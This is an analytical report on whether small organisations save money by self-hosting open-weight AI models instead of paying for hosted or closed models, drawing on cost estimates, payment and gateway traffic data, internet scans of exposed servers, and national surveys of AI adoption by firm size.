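Owning hardware can be much cheaper for an organisation with enough work. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) compares cloud prices with the cost of owning a system of eight Nvidia B300s, which are newer data-centre processors. The owned system was 2 to 26 times cheaper, depending on the model. Running Qwen3-235B on a large set of academic questions cost $92 in the cloud and $7 on the owned system. But these figures are for a heavily used system, and few organisations with 40 staff would have enough work for eight such processors.

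*Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that Nvidia's A800, a data-centre card, costs about $0.79 an hour in depreciation, power and maintenance. It recommends renting for small or fluctuating workloads and owning for sustained heavy ones. IntuitionLabs' *Hosted AI APIs vs Self-Hosted Models* (2026) finds no break-even point that holds for every organisation. The insurer GEICO's *When “Cheaper” LLM Hosting Gets Expensive* warns that idle processors can multiply the cost of a token. However, IntuitionLabs gives exactly the same cost range as Patil, and GEICO describes a tool with much the same inputs as Patil's, so neither adds much independent evidence.

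The studies reach different conclusions about whether self-hosting is cheap mainly because they assume different workloads; their underlying costs are compatible. Those that assume a fully used machine find self-hosting several times cheaper, while Patil's measurements and Knoop and Holtmann's low-volume case show the savings shrinking or disappearing as the load falls.

### The example firm's costs in late 2026

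Closed models now vary widely in price. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* lists GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest current model, at $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, gives $2 and $10 for the mid-priced GPT-6.2 Sol, and $8 and $40 for Claude Fable 5.2.

The open model Kimi K3.1 Pro costs the same as Sol but is too large for the firm to run, so a fair comparison between hosted and local use needs a smaller model. The table uses Qwen3.8-27B and assumes a host charges $0.50 per million tokens read and $2 per million written. If the real price were four times higher, the hosted model would still cost $32 a month.

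*The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* estimates that an H100 costs about $2.60 an hour, which is close to rental rates in mid-2026. One H100 has enough memory to run Qwen3.8-27B for ten people. The firm could switch it off outside working hours, though someone would have to automate that and check that the model loads each morning. The costs of both self-hosted options include $240 for four hours of staff time.

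| Way of using a model | Monthly cost | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna (closed) | $1.80 | $0.18 |
| Qwen3.8-27B from a host, assumed price | $8 | $0.80 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (closed) | $36 | $3.60 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro from Moonshot (open) | $36 | $3.60 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | $144 | $14.40 |
| Qwen3.8-27B on the firm's own desktop | $358 | $35.80 |
| Qwen3.8-27B on a rented H100, working hours only | $656 | $65.60 |
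| Qwen3.8-27B on a rented H100, all month | $2,138 | $213.80 |

The desktop costs more than twice as much as the best closed model in the table and runs a weaker model. Without staff time, it would cost $118 a month, less than Claude Fable 5.2 but over three times as much as Sol.

Renting is the most expensive choice because the firm pays for a processor far more powerful than it needs. A smaller card would rent for less, but even if upkeep were free and the firm rented only during working hours, the card would have to cost about 22 cents an hour to match the price of Sol.

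The cheapest closed model may be the most relevant comparison. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, suggests Luna for routine extraction and summarisation, which also suit a small local model. The firm would have to test which does better on its own documents. But if Luna is good enough, the entire office can use it for less than $2 a month, which is less than any local machine would cost.

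These figures are for access priced by the token, which somebody has to connect to the programs staff use. A firm without a programmer would probably buy chat subscriptions instead, at a fixed fee per person. It would then pay more than $36, which would make a local machine look somewhat better. But the local machine also needs software for staff to use, and the firm would still have to set that up.

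### Staff hours, heavier use and the mix of tokens

Staff time is the hardest cost to estimate. A tianpan.co blog post (2026) puts the engineering time for self-hosting at $6,000 a month, or 100 hours at $60 an hour. It gives little support for this figure, and it describes companies that build AI into their products. An office with one desktop and a simple chat page could need much less. Only the extra hours count as a cost of self-hosting, because someone also has to manage accounts and help colleagues with a hosted service.

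The table shows how long the $4,000 desktop would take to pay for itself under different assumptions. "Never" means upkeep and electricity cost more each month than the service would.

| Service that the desktop replaces | Monthly bill | No staff time | One hour a month | Four hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol, 10 million tokens | $36 | 138 months | Never | Never |
| Claude Fable 5.2, 10 million tokens | $144 | 29 months | 52 months | Never |
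| GPT-6.2 Sol, 100 million tokens | $360 | 11 months | 14 months | 35 months |
| GPT-6 Luna, 100 million tokens | $18 | 30 years | Never | Never |

A firm with ten times the example firm's workload could thus recover the price of the desktop within about three years, if a 27B model can replace Sol for its work. But its 100 million tokens a month would keep the machine busy almost every working hour. Staff would wait a long time for answers at peak times unless the firm moved some of the work to the evening.

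Programmers who use coding agents can reach much higher volumes. At every step, an agent sends the model its instructions, the relevant code and the results so far, so the model reads the same text many times. If five programmers together use 1 billion tokens a month, of which the model reads 950 million and writes 50 million, the monthly bill would be $2,400 at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written.

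But services charge much less for repeated text because they can reuse the stored KV cache. OpenAI charges $0.10 per million repeated tokens for GPT-6.1 Sol, 95% less than its usual input price. If 90% of what the agents send is repeated, the bill falls from $2,400 to $776. Ignoring this discount would make self-hosting look three times as valuable as it is.

The $4,000 desktop could not generate 50 million tokens in working hours, but an H100 could. Renting one for those hours would cost $656 a month including staff time, which would save the five programmers $120 compared with Sol. They would lose that saving if the team spent two extra hours correcting the weaker model's output. The same work would cost $43 with GPT-6 Luna.

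The share of tokens that the model writes affects the bill less than the total volume does, but it can still double the bill. Ten million tokens on Sol cost $24 if the model writes 5% of them, $36 if it writes 20%, as at the example firm, and $60 if it writes half. Reasoning raises the cost because the service also charges for the steps the model writes before its answer. On a local machine, the same reasoning costs almost no extra money, but staff have to wait for it.

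### Why falling prices lengthen the payback

A buyer pays for a machine upfront and recovers the money by avoiding future service bills, so the savings shrink if services get cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. They tracked the lowest cost of reaching each score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost of answering a difficult science question with 75% accuracy fell from 30 cents in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

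The price of achieving a given score falls fastest soon after a model first reaches it. It drops at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. The slower rate is probably more relevant to a small organisation, since routine office tasks rarely need abilities that AI has only just acquired.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) analyses over 21,000 posted prices and finds a much slower decline. The price of the same model fell by about 10% a year, while prices adjusted for improvements in quality fell by about 52% a year. The cost of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more and more tokens. Epoch AI tracks whichever model is cheapest at each moment, so its estimate fits a customer who switches whenever a cheaper model appears. Zhu's figures are closer to what a customer who switches less often would see.

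Falling service prices can greatly weaken the case for buying a machine. Suppose a firm pays $360 a month for a service, or $4,320 a year, and considers a $4,000 machine instead. If the service's price falls steadily by a factor of f each year, all the firm's future bills for the same work add up to $4,320 ÷ ln f, where ln is the natural logarithm. With a 13-fold fall each year, they total about $1,700, so the machine can never pay for itself. Including electricity and staff costs, which the table omits, would make the purchase look worse.

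| Yearly fall in the price of the service | All future bills | Time to recover $4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 11 months |
| 10% | $43,200 | 12 months |
| 52% | $5,900 | 19 months |
| 4.7-fold | $2,800 | Never |
| 13-fold | $1,700 | Never |

Break-even estimates can change quickly when a cheaper model is released. Pan and colleagues estimated that a $2,000 card running a 32B model at full capacity, with their mix of tokens, would break even against GPT-5 in 2.3 months. Against GPT-6 Luna, released about a year after their study, the same card would need more than five years.

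However, a machine's owner can also download better models as they appear, so the quality it offers can improve after purchase. A customer who always wants the newest model may also see no price cut. According to Willison, OpenAI kept Sol at $2 and $10 through three versions between September and November 2026, although that was half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol. For such a customer, both options improve over time and the bill stays about the same, so the first rows of the table are more realistic. The price decline matters most to an organisation whose needs are fixed, such as one that sorts the same kind of email every day.

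### When buying or renting still makes sense

Privacy can justify the cost of a local machine, which is modest for a whole organisation. The example firm would pay $322 a month more for its own desktop than for GPT-6.2 Sol, or about $8 per employee. Suppose a 40-person clinic is not allowed to send patient records to any outside company. The desktop is worth its $358 a month if it saves each person nine minutes a month, with their time valued at $60 an hour, or 18 minutes at $30 an hour.

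The clinic would have to be sure its rules exclude outside companies. If they allow a hosting company with a suitable contract, the hosted model is again far cheaper. A rented processor is a compromise that Knoop and Holtmann consider more private than a shared service, but with limited guarantees.

Steady volume is a good reason to buy hardware only if the service being replaced is fairly expensive. A firm that scans and classifies documents through the night could use the $4,000 desktop for all 730 hours of the month and process about 450 million tokens. With four hours of upkeep, the tokens would cost about $0.85 per million. That is less than a quarter of Sol's price, but about the same as the assumed price of hosted Qwen3.8-27B and nearly five times Luna's price.

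Renting can be the cheapest option for a large one-off job. Patil's H100, when fully loaded, generated over 9,000 tokens a second with a model that activates 3 billion parameters per token. At that speed, it could process 200 million input tokens and generate 100 million output tokens in three hours, for $8 to $21 depending on the rental price. The same job would cost $70 with GPT-6 Luna. An hour spent setting up the machine would cancel the saving, but on a job ten times larger the organisation would save around $500 or more.

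An organisation that already owns a suitable computer, such as a workstation for design or video editing, risks the least by trying an open model. It has already paid for the hardware, and the electricity costs a few dollars a month at most. Its staff can test the model at their own pace and will soon find out how many hours of upkeep it needs. A firm that would have to buy the machine could rent a similar graphics card for a week to learn the same thing before spending $4,000.

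## Records of actual use: payments, traffic and internet scans

Few businesses buy open-weight models, but those that do use them heavily. In one large set of payment records from 2026, about 6% of US businesses that bought AI used a service that sells access to open models. That year, open models came to process more than half of all tokens on two services that pass requests to many models. Internet scans have found well over 100,000 machines running open models, though they can't show how many belong to small organisations.

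| Record | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | Businesses that pay for AI, and how much they spend | Free use, open models inside other software, and models on machines the business already owns |
| Traffic | Tokens that each model reads and writes | How many customers there are and how large they are, and requests that don't pass through the service |
| Internet scans | Machines that answer requests from strangers | Secured machines, and usually who owns the ones they find |

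None of these records would reveal a clinic running a model on a well-secured machine in its own office. A payment record would show only the purchase of a computer, no outside company would handle the clinic's requests to the model, and an internet scan would get no response. The records are therefore much better evidence about hosted open models than about self-hosting.

### Who pays for access to open models

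Ramp, a US company that provides corporate cards and bill payment, tracks what its business customers spend on AI. It can't always tell which model a customer uses, so it counts payments to model-serving platforms as a proxy for open-model use. These platforms sell access to hundreds of models, including closed ones.

In January 2026, 4.5% of the businesses that paid for AI used such a platform, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026). By June the share was 5.8%. It was 6.1% in July, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, and 6.4% in August, according to *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026). The August figure is equivalent to 3.6% of all businesses in the data.

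Ramp thinks the true share using open models is probably lower than 6.4%, because some customers use the platforms only for closed models. But the figure also misses businesses that buy hosted open models through Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud, because they don't appear as customers of a model-serving platform. The 6.4% is therefore a rough indication that direct purchases are uncommon.

In June, the median business using these platforms spent $248 per employee on AI, about 23 times the $10.59 spent by the median business that paid for AI. Total spending by the businesses on these platforms is rising, which Ramp interprets as a sign that cheaper models let them do more with AI.

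Most businesses on model-serving platforms use open models alongside closed ones. In June, 96.4% of them also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. The other 3.6% are only about 2 in every 1,000 businesses that buy AI, and some of those may have paid another closed developer, such as Google. Ramp also found that businesses buying AI for the first time still choose the American model companies, so a small firm with no AI experience is likely to start with a closed model.

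Ramp's *Inside the rapidly growing, and surprisingly narrow, AI infrastructure market* (2026) covers 25 companies that host models or rent out processors. In the last quarter of 2025, about 1,900 Ramp customers paid at least one of them, compared with 21,500 that paid a model developer such as OpenAI. The 1,900 spent an average of $142,000 each that quarter.

A few very large contracts raise that average. CoreWeave, which rents out data-centre processors, received $1.7 million per customer. OpenRouter, the marketplace that Nagle and Yue studied, had the most customers, about 700, but received an average of only $6,000 from each. That is still $2,000 a month, over 50 times what the example firm would pay for tokens from Kimi K3.1 Pro.

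These figures include some self-hosting on rented processors, but Ramp can't separate it from other uses of those processors, such as training an image model or running a simulation. Ramp also can't identify payments for processors at Amazon, Google or Microsoft, where a small firm may already have an account.

### Small and large buyers

The payment data do show a gap between small and large businesses in AI use generally. In September 2026, Ramp (2026) found that 50.0% of small businesses in its data paid for AI, compared with 62.5% of medium-sized and 65.7% of large ones. Ramp groups businesses by size using a model based on revenue and headcount, so its groups may not match the EU definitions.

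The gap between small and large businesses was 15.7 percentage points in both August and September, but two months is too short to show a trend. More importantly, Ramp doesn't break down its figures for model-serving platforms by business size, so they can't show whether open models are helping small businesses catch up. Ramp's data also leave out people who use free services or pay with a personal account, which may be especially common in very small firms.

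Direct payments to developers of open models are rarer still. In September, 0.3% of businesses paid DeepSeek and 0.2% paid Mistral. These figures exclude customers who used their models through another host, so they are better evidence about the developers' own services than about their models.

Spending is also very uneven. Kharazian (2026), Ramp's lead economist, reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue. These are mostly technology, finance and technical-services companies with venture-capital funding, according to Kharazian. Some of them may have few employees, but they have little in common with other small organisations such as dental practices. A ten-person start-up that spends $248 per employee on AI each month pays $2,480 in total, so a lower token price could matter a great deal to it.

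Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October. Customer service's share grew fastest, from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. Kharazian considers customer service well suited to cheap, fast models, and a small open model seems adequate for answering routine customer questions. But cheap closed models such as GPT-6 Luna compete for the same work.

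In September, the median business that paid for AI spent $15.70 per employee. At that rate, the example firm of 40 people would spend $628 a month. That is far more than the $36 its tokens would cost, probably because most businesses buy subscriptions. It is also more than the estimated $358 for running a model on the firm's own desktop.

A firm with a bill of $628 could therefore save $270 a month by switching to its own machine, if a 27B model were good enough for everything its staff do. It could save more by connecting a similar chat page to GPT-6.2 Sol instead, which would cost $276 a month, made up of $36 for tokens and $240 for the same four hours of staff time. The high cost of subscriptions is a better reason to pay by the token than to self-host.

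### Why closed prices may fall without much switching

Ramp's price index fell by 41% between March and September 2026, from $1.15 to $0.68 per million tokens. Ramp attributes the fall to price cuts by OpenAI and Anthropic and to businesses choosing their cheaper models. It says adoption of open or Chinese models does not seem to be responsible.

That doesn't rule out an effect from open models. If a closed developer cuts its price to keep customers from leaving, few will appear in the records as having switched. But payment records don't show whether a price cut was due to open models, competition between closed developers or falling computing costs.

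### Open models' share of tokens

Several companies run gateways, which let a customer use many models through one connection. OpenRouter is the best known. Vercel, a web hosting company, runs one for developers, and Databricks runs one for companies that keep their data on its platform.

Nagle and Yue found in November 2025 that closed models accounted for 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, although they cost about six times as much per token as open models on average. At that price ratio, closed models would receive about 96% of the money spent.

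Open models' share grew quickly in 2026. The table shows their share of tokens on each gateway. The April figure for OpenRouter is inferred from data that run until that month.

| Gateway | Date | Open models' share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | 2025 | 20% |
| OpenRouter | April 2026 | About 45% |
| OpenRouter | June 2026 | 69% |
| Vercel | April 2026 | 11% |
| Vercel | June 2026 | Nearly 33% |
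| Vercel | August 2026 | 56% |
| Databricks | July 2026 | 7% |
| Databricks | November 2026 | 31% |

The 69% figure comes from the investor Tunguz, who counted only tokens from models that could be classed as open or closed. Vercel's figures come from its *AI Gateway Production Index July 2026* (2026) and Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026). Blake's *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (2026) gives the exact shares for Databricks, 7.3% and 30.9%.

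The three gateways can't be compared directly because they count different things. Databricks counts only tokens sent to models it hosts. If a customer switches from a closed model elsewhere to an open one on Databricks, the open share rises, but the closed tokens were never in the total. Databricks also sells both kinds of model and publishes articles recommending a mix. Still, the open share rose on all three gateways, so the increase is unlikely to be due to one company's customers or way of counting.

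The Databricks figures cover more than 10,000 organisations, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026), and Databricks describes its gateway's users as enterprises. If large companies are adopting open models this quickly, small ones may not catch up with them, even if they also save money.

### The estimate of $24.8 billion in savings

Nagle and Yue also estimated how much money customers could have saved in 2025 by using open models more. They looked for cases where someone used a closed model although an open one was cheaper and scored at least as well on benchmarks, and calculated the effect of moving all the tokens in those cases to the open model. The average price would have fallen by more than 70%. Across the whole market, they put the saving at $24.8 billion, which implies total spending of about $35 billion.

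This is much larger than their estimate that spending would rise by 1.0% to 3.5% if open models disappeared. The smaller figure measures what customers save with open models now, while the larger one measures what they could save by switching. The two can both be correct if most customers who would save money by switching have not done so.

The $24.8 billion estimate relies on several assumptions. The first is that open models perform as well as their public benchmark scores suggest. They tend to do worse on private tests, so some customers who seemed to be overpaying may have tried the cheaper model on their own work and found it worse.

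Applying OpenRouter's prices to the whole market is also risky. OpenRouter's customers pay by the token and can change models by editing a line in their software. Much of the other spending is on subscriptions or contracts, which are harder to switch. If only half of the $35 billion could move, the saving would be half as large. The estimate also assumes that hosts could serve the extra customers without raising prices, which is doubtful when processors are scarce.

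Nagle and Yue suggest that customers may stay with closed models because of switching costs, brand loyalty or lack of information. If the reason is lack of information, better advice could save them money. But a firm that would have to rewrite and retest its software has good reason to stay. For the example firm, a 70% saving on a $36 monthly bill is about $25, the cost of 25 minutes of staff time.

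Applications appear to switch between models less often than the design of these gateways might suggest. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) finds that 35.8% of applications on OpenRouter used two or more models in the latest month. At least half sent all their tokens to a single model.

### Why a large share of tokens may mean few customers

A token share is a poor measure of how many organisations use open models. Suppose 100 firms like the example firm each use 10 million tokens a month, all on closed models, and one start-up uses a billion tokens on an open model. Open models then have half of the tokens but about 1% of the customers. AI spending among businesses using Ramp is so concentrated that this example is probably not far from reality.

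Token share is also a poor measure of spending. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* finds that open models receive only about 15% of the dollars spent on OpenRouter, and that their token share overstates their economic weight roughly threefold. These figures imply that open models account for about 45% of tokens, and that closed tokens cost around 4.6 times as much as open ones. On Vercel, open tokens cost about a tenth of the average price in June, so they made up nearly a third of tokens but only about 3% of spending.

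The 15% is still much higher than the 4% implied by Nagle and Yue's figures. The two studies may measure prices differently, but the increase is large enough to suggest that customers are spending more on open models as well as sending them more text. A small buyer benefits from the low price per token whatever the total revenue.

A few models can also dominate the count. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* for the week to 7 December 2026 put a DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash 1017, in first place with 77.8 trillion tokens, more than the rest of the top ten combined. Tencent's Hy4 flash came fifth, even though its use fell by 65% in a week. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, in ninth place, was free. Developers often try a new or free model and then stop using it, so a monthly or quarterly average is more informative than any single week.

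Chinese models and open models are different groups, though press reports sometimes treat them as the same. Some Chinese companies keep their best models closed, and OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Amazon have all released open ones. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that six Chinese models processed 111 trillion of OpenRouter's 210 trillion tokens (53%) in the week to 22 November, but this share doesn't measure the use of open models.

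OpenRouter also handles only a small part of the market, at 210 trillion tokens a week, or 30 trillion a day. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, reports that the hosting company Fireworks processes more than 40 trillion a day just for models that its customers have adapted. Amazon and Microsoft probably host much more, but Lambert has not seen either publish a separate figure for open models, and calls all current measurements of adoption "incredibly imprecise".

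### Open models inside other companies' products

Some of the best-known users of open models are large technology companies. A November 2026 report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees, covered by The Record, lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among American companies using Chinese open-weight models. The chairs consider this a security risk, so they had good reason to choose famous names. All three companies have engineers who can test a model and build software around it, so their use of these models doesn't show that a typical small firm could do the same.

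These companies do show another way open models can reach small organisations. A five-person web-design agency that pays for Cursor may be using an open model without having chosen to, and perhaps without knowing. The same could be true of a shop whose customer-service software includes a chatbot. In both cases the software company does the testing, hosting and upkeep.

Neither payment nor traffic records can measure this benefit well. A payment record shows only that the agency paid for Cursor, and a gateway attributes the tokens to the software company. The agency gains only if the software company passes on some of the saving, through a lower price or a better product, instead of keeping it all as profit.

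### What internet scans find

Scans provide the most direct evidence of self-hosting. A scanner sends a short request to a very large number of internet addresses and records which ones answer as a particular kind of server. In 2026, SentinelLABS, a security company's research team, and Censys, which scans the internet commercially, used this method to look for Ollama, a free program for running open models on one's own computer.

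Researchers scanning the internet found 175,108 Ollama servers over 293 days. The count is cumulative, so it doesn't show how many were running at once. Most appeared only now and then, and a core of about 23,000 accounted for the majority of the observations. One machine may also be counted more than once, because the internet address of a home or small office can change.

The models on these servers were mostly small, most commonly with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Of the quantised versions, 72% used 4 bits, which saves memory. At 4.8 bits per parameter, models of this size need 5 to 8 GB for their weights, so they fit on an ordinary graphics card. People who run open models themselves therefore often use models far less capable than those that lead the benchmarks or the OpenRouter rankings.

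Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, searched for more kinds of software and found 320,102 public services across 15 programs, which shows that exposure is not limited to Ollama. The two scans counted different things, so the higher number is not evidence that self-hosting was more common in 2025. Over 40% of the services used unencrypted connections, which let others on the same network read the user's prompts and the model's replies.

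These scans have a serious sampling bias. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, so a server appears in a scan only if someone has made it reachable from outside and has not restricted access. The 175,108 exposed servers would imply a total of 17.5 million if 1% of all Ollama servers are exposed, or about 876,000 if 20% are, and the scans don't measure this percentage.

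The exposed servers may also differ from the hidden ones. They probably include many run by students, hobbyists and developers who used a machine briefly and forgot about it. An organisation that bought a $6,000 desktop to protect client files is more likely to have secured it, and may well run a larger model. An internet address seldom shows whether the owner is a company, let alone how many people it employs. The model sizes common in the scans are therefore only weak evidence of what small offices use.

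### The security work that comes with self-hosting

The scans are better evidence that people often secure these servers badly. Hou and colleagues found that Ollama servers answered more than 35% of requests sent without a login. A stranger who can send requests to a firm's model can use the firm's processor and electricity and slow the model down for staff.

The damage can be worse if the model is connected to other systems. Nearly half of the servers that SentinelLABS and Censys found were set up to let the model use tools. An office might give its model access to a document archive so that staff can ask about old contracts. If the server accepts requests from anyone, outsiders may be able to ask about them too.

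This matters most to organisations with the strongest reason to self-host. A clinic may buy its own machine because it can't send patient records to another company, but one wrong setting could leave the records less private than they would be with a reputable host.

Basic precautions are not complicated for someone with some networking experience. The server should be reachable only from the office network or through an encrypted connection to it, and each user should have a login. Someone has to install updates, remove the accounts of people who leave and check the settings after every change. A simple check is to try to reach the server from a phone that is not on the office network.

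The four staff hours a month in the earlier cost estimate don't include security checks. One more hour would add $60, more than the example firm's monthly bill for GPT-6.2 Sol. A firm that already pays a contractor to look after its network might be able to add the server to that contract for less.

Rented processors need particular care because a cloud machine often has a public internet address from the start, whereas an office desktop usually sits behind a router that blocks outside requests. A firm that rents a machine for a week's trial could expose it on the first day, so the test data should contain nothing confidential until someone has checked the settings.

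With a hosted open model, the hosting company secures the server. The customer still has to protect its accounts and the access keys its software uses, but this is much less work than securing a server. It also has to trust the host with its data. An organisation with no technical staff may reasonably conclude that a host's security team will protect ordinary business data better than it could itself.

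## Surveys of firms by size

Official surveys in Germany, Latvia and Spain find that small firms use AI less often than large ones. Across OECD countries, the gap grew by 11 percentage points between 2023 and 2025. Spanish data show a similar pattern for open-source AI. Firms without AI often say that they have no use for it or lack the skills, so cost is one obstacle among several.

### AI use of any kind

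In Germany, 37% of firms with at least ten staff used AI in 2026, up from 26% in 2025, according to the national statistics office's *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (Destatis, 2026). *Befragung zu IT-Technologien* (Knauth, 2026) reports that 73% of large firms in the survey used AI, compared with 33% of small ones. The share among small firms had risen quickly, though, from 23% in 2025, according to *Firm Size and Sector Gaps in Enterprise AI Adoption* (Syka, 2026).

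The difference is larger in Latvia, where 62.9% of large firms, 28.8% of medium-sized firms and 15.3% of small firms used AI in 2026, according to Centrālā statistikas pārvalde's *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026). Adoption is higher in Finland, where Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports that 83% of firms with at least 100 staff used AI.

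*SME AI adoption gap widens*, from the International Council for Small Business, summarises OECD figures on AI use by firm size. Between 2023 and 2025, AI use rose from 7% to 17.5% among small firms, from 13.6% to 29.5% among medium-sized firms, and from 30.4% to 52.1% among large firms.

| Survey | Small firms | Large firms | Gap in percentage points | Large firms' share ÷ small firms' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
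| OECD, 2023 | 7.0% | 30.4% | 23.4 | 4.3 |
| OECD, 2025 | 17.5% | 52.1% | 34.6 | 3.0 |
| Germany, 2026 | 33% | 73% | 40 | 2.2 |
| Latvia, 2026 | 15.3% | 62.9% | 47.6 | 4.1 |

Comparing firm sizes within one survey is safer than comparing levels of AI use between surveys. In Germany alone, estimates range from 20% among SMEs in 2022 to 2024, reported by the state-owned development bank KfW, to 61% among firms in industry and related services in late 2026, reported in *KI in Unternehmen* (Engels and Scheufen, 2026). Statistics Finland also warns that its own figures are somewhat uncertain because the concept of AI is ambiguous.

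The EU's official surveys also leave out firms with fewer than ten staff. KfW's *Small and medium-sized enterprises are increasingly using artificial intelligence* (2026) includes them and finds that 19% of businesses with fewer than five employees used AI, compared with 36% of those with more than 50. The smallest businesses may therefore be closer to larger ones in AI use than the official figures suggest.

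### Why the gap can widen in points and narrow as a ratio

The share of small firms using AI grew 2.5-fold across the OECD, while the share of large firms grew 1.7-fold. The gap between them still widened in percentage points, because small firms started from such a low level that their faster growth added only 10.5 points, compared with 21.7 for large firms.

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again once most firms have them. Suppose small firms follow the same curve as large ones, but a few years later. A useful measure is then the number of users for every 100 non-users. If this number is always five times as high among large firms as among small ones, AI use develops as follows:

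| Large firms using AI | Small firms using AI | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 8 | 4.6 |
| 30% | 8% | 22 | 3.8 |
| 50% | 17% | 33 | 3.0 |
| 70% | 32% | 38 | 2.2 |
| 90% | 64% | 26 | 1.4 |
| 98% | 91% | 7 | 1.1 |

The OECD figures for 2023 and 2025 are close to the second and third rows, and the German figures for 2026 are close to the fourth. On this pattern, the gap in points would soon peak and then shrink, while the ratio would fall throughout, even without any help for small firms. A wider gap is therefore weak evidence that cheap AI has not helped small firms, and a lower ratio is equally weak evidence that it has helped them catch up.

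A fall in the multiple that the example holds at five would be a better sign of catching up. Across the OECD, it fell from 5.8 to 5.1 between 2023 and 2025. Free closed chatbots could explain this small improvement just as well as open models could.

Part of the gap may also come from how the surveys define a user. A firm counts as one if it has at least one AI technology, and a large firm has more teams that might adopt one. Suppose every team of ten people has a 10% chance of using AI, independently of the others. Then 34% of firms with 40 staff would count as users, and 93% of firms with 250, even though an employee is equally likely to work with AI in both. Teams in the same firm influence one another, so the real effect is probably smaller.

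This way of counting also doesn't measure how much a firm does with AI. A firm that uses one translation tool counts the same as one that has automated its customer service. ICSB argues that most small firms still use AI only in simple ways, while the productivity gains come from building it into a firm's operations. If so, the gap between small and large firms is wider than the adoption figures show.

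### The claim that smaller firms use more open-source AI

Supporters of open models sometimes say that smaller firms adopt open-source AI more than large ones do. The claim rests on a 2024 survey by the Linux Foundation, a non-profit, and a 2025 report commissioned by Meta repeated the claim. Both organisations had an interest in the result, because the Linux Foundation supports open-source software and Meta was publishing its own open-weight models at the time.

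The larger problem is that the survey question was about the share of a firm's AI infrastructure that was open source, not whether the firm ran an open-weight model. AI infrastructure can include programming libraries, databases and monitoring tools, much of which has been free for years.

Averaging the open-source share of firms' infrastructure can make small firms look like heavier users of open-weight models than large firms, even when the small firms use none. Suppose a five-person start-up builds a chatbot from four open-source programs and a closed model from OpenAI. Its infrastructure is 80% open source, but it uses no open-weight model. A bank with 100 components, 40 of them open source, scores only 40%, even if three of the 40 are open-weight models that it runs itself.

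Results for small firms also depend on how many of the respondents are start-ups. According to *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), from Germany's digital industry association Bitkom, 82% of start-ups make strong use of AI's potential, compared with 3% of businesses overall. More than a third of the start-ups train their own models, and one in five uses models from China. Many of these Chinese models, though not all, are probably open-weight.

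A survey that over-represents start-ups can overstate how many small firms run open models. Suppose, for illustration, that 35% of start-ups and 2% of other small firms run them. If start-ups make up half of the small firms in the sample but only 3% of those in the country, the survey will show 18.5% of small firms running open models, when the true share is about 3%.

### Official data on modified open-source AI

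The EU's survey of technology use in firms asks those that use AI how they obtained it. One possible answer is open-source software that their own employees modified. Spain's statistics office, INE, publishes the answers by firm size. In its October 2024 figures, 19.8% of small firms that use AI gave this answer, compared with 28.8% of large ones.

| How Spanish AI users obtained their AI, 2024 | 10 to 49 staff | 50 to 249 staff | 250 or more staff | Large ÷ small |
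|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-to-use commercial software | 43.1% | 47.8% | 55.7% | 1.3 |
| Open-source software modified by own staff | 19.8% | 23.1% | 28.8% | 1.5 |
| Software from outside developers they hired | 29.0% | 34.6% | 50.0% | 1.7 |
| Software developed by own staff | 17.8% | 26.5% | 35.0% | 2.0 |
| Commercial software modified by own staff | 13.6% | 20.3% | 30.6% | 2.3 |

These percentages understate the gap because small firms are far less likely to use AI. In Spain, 9.5% of small firms used it in 2024, compared with 45.3% of large ones. Among all firms, including those that don't use AI, 1.9% of small ones, 4.9% of medium-sized ones and 13.0% of large ones had modified open-source AI, so large firms were about seven times as likely as small ones to have done so.

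However, small firms lag less in open-source AI than in the other two methods that depend on their own staff. Among firms that use AI, large ones were 2.3 times as likely as small ones to modify commercial software, but only 1.5 times as likely to modify open-source software. A free licence and open code may well make modifying software more feasible for a small firm that already employs someone who can do it.

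The Spanish data also suggest how the Linux Foundation's result could be right about infrastructure but misleading about adoption. Firms could give several answers, and large AI users gave two on average, while small ones gave 1.2. Modified open-source software makes up a slightly larger share of the answers from small firms (16%) than from large ones (14%), even though a smaller proportion of small AI users chose it.

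Small firms have made some progress. In an earlier edition of INE's survey, probably from 2021, 13.5% of small firms that used AI had modified open-source AI, compared with 26.9% of large ones. They made up 0.9% of all small firms and 8.9% of all large ones. By 2024 the small firms' share had doubled, and the large firms' share had risen by nearly half. As with AI in general, the ratio of the large firms' share to the small firms' share fell, but the gap grew from 8 to 11 percentage points.

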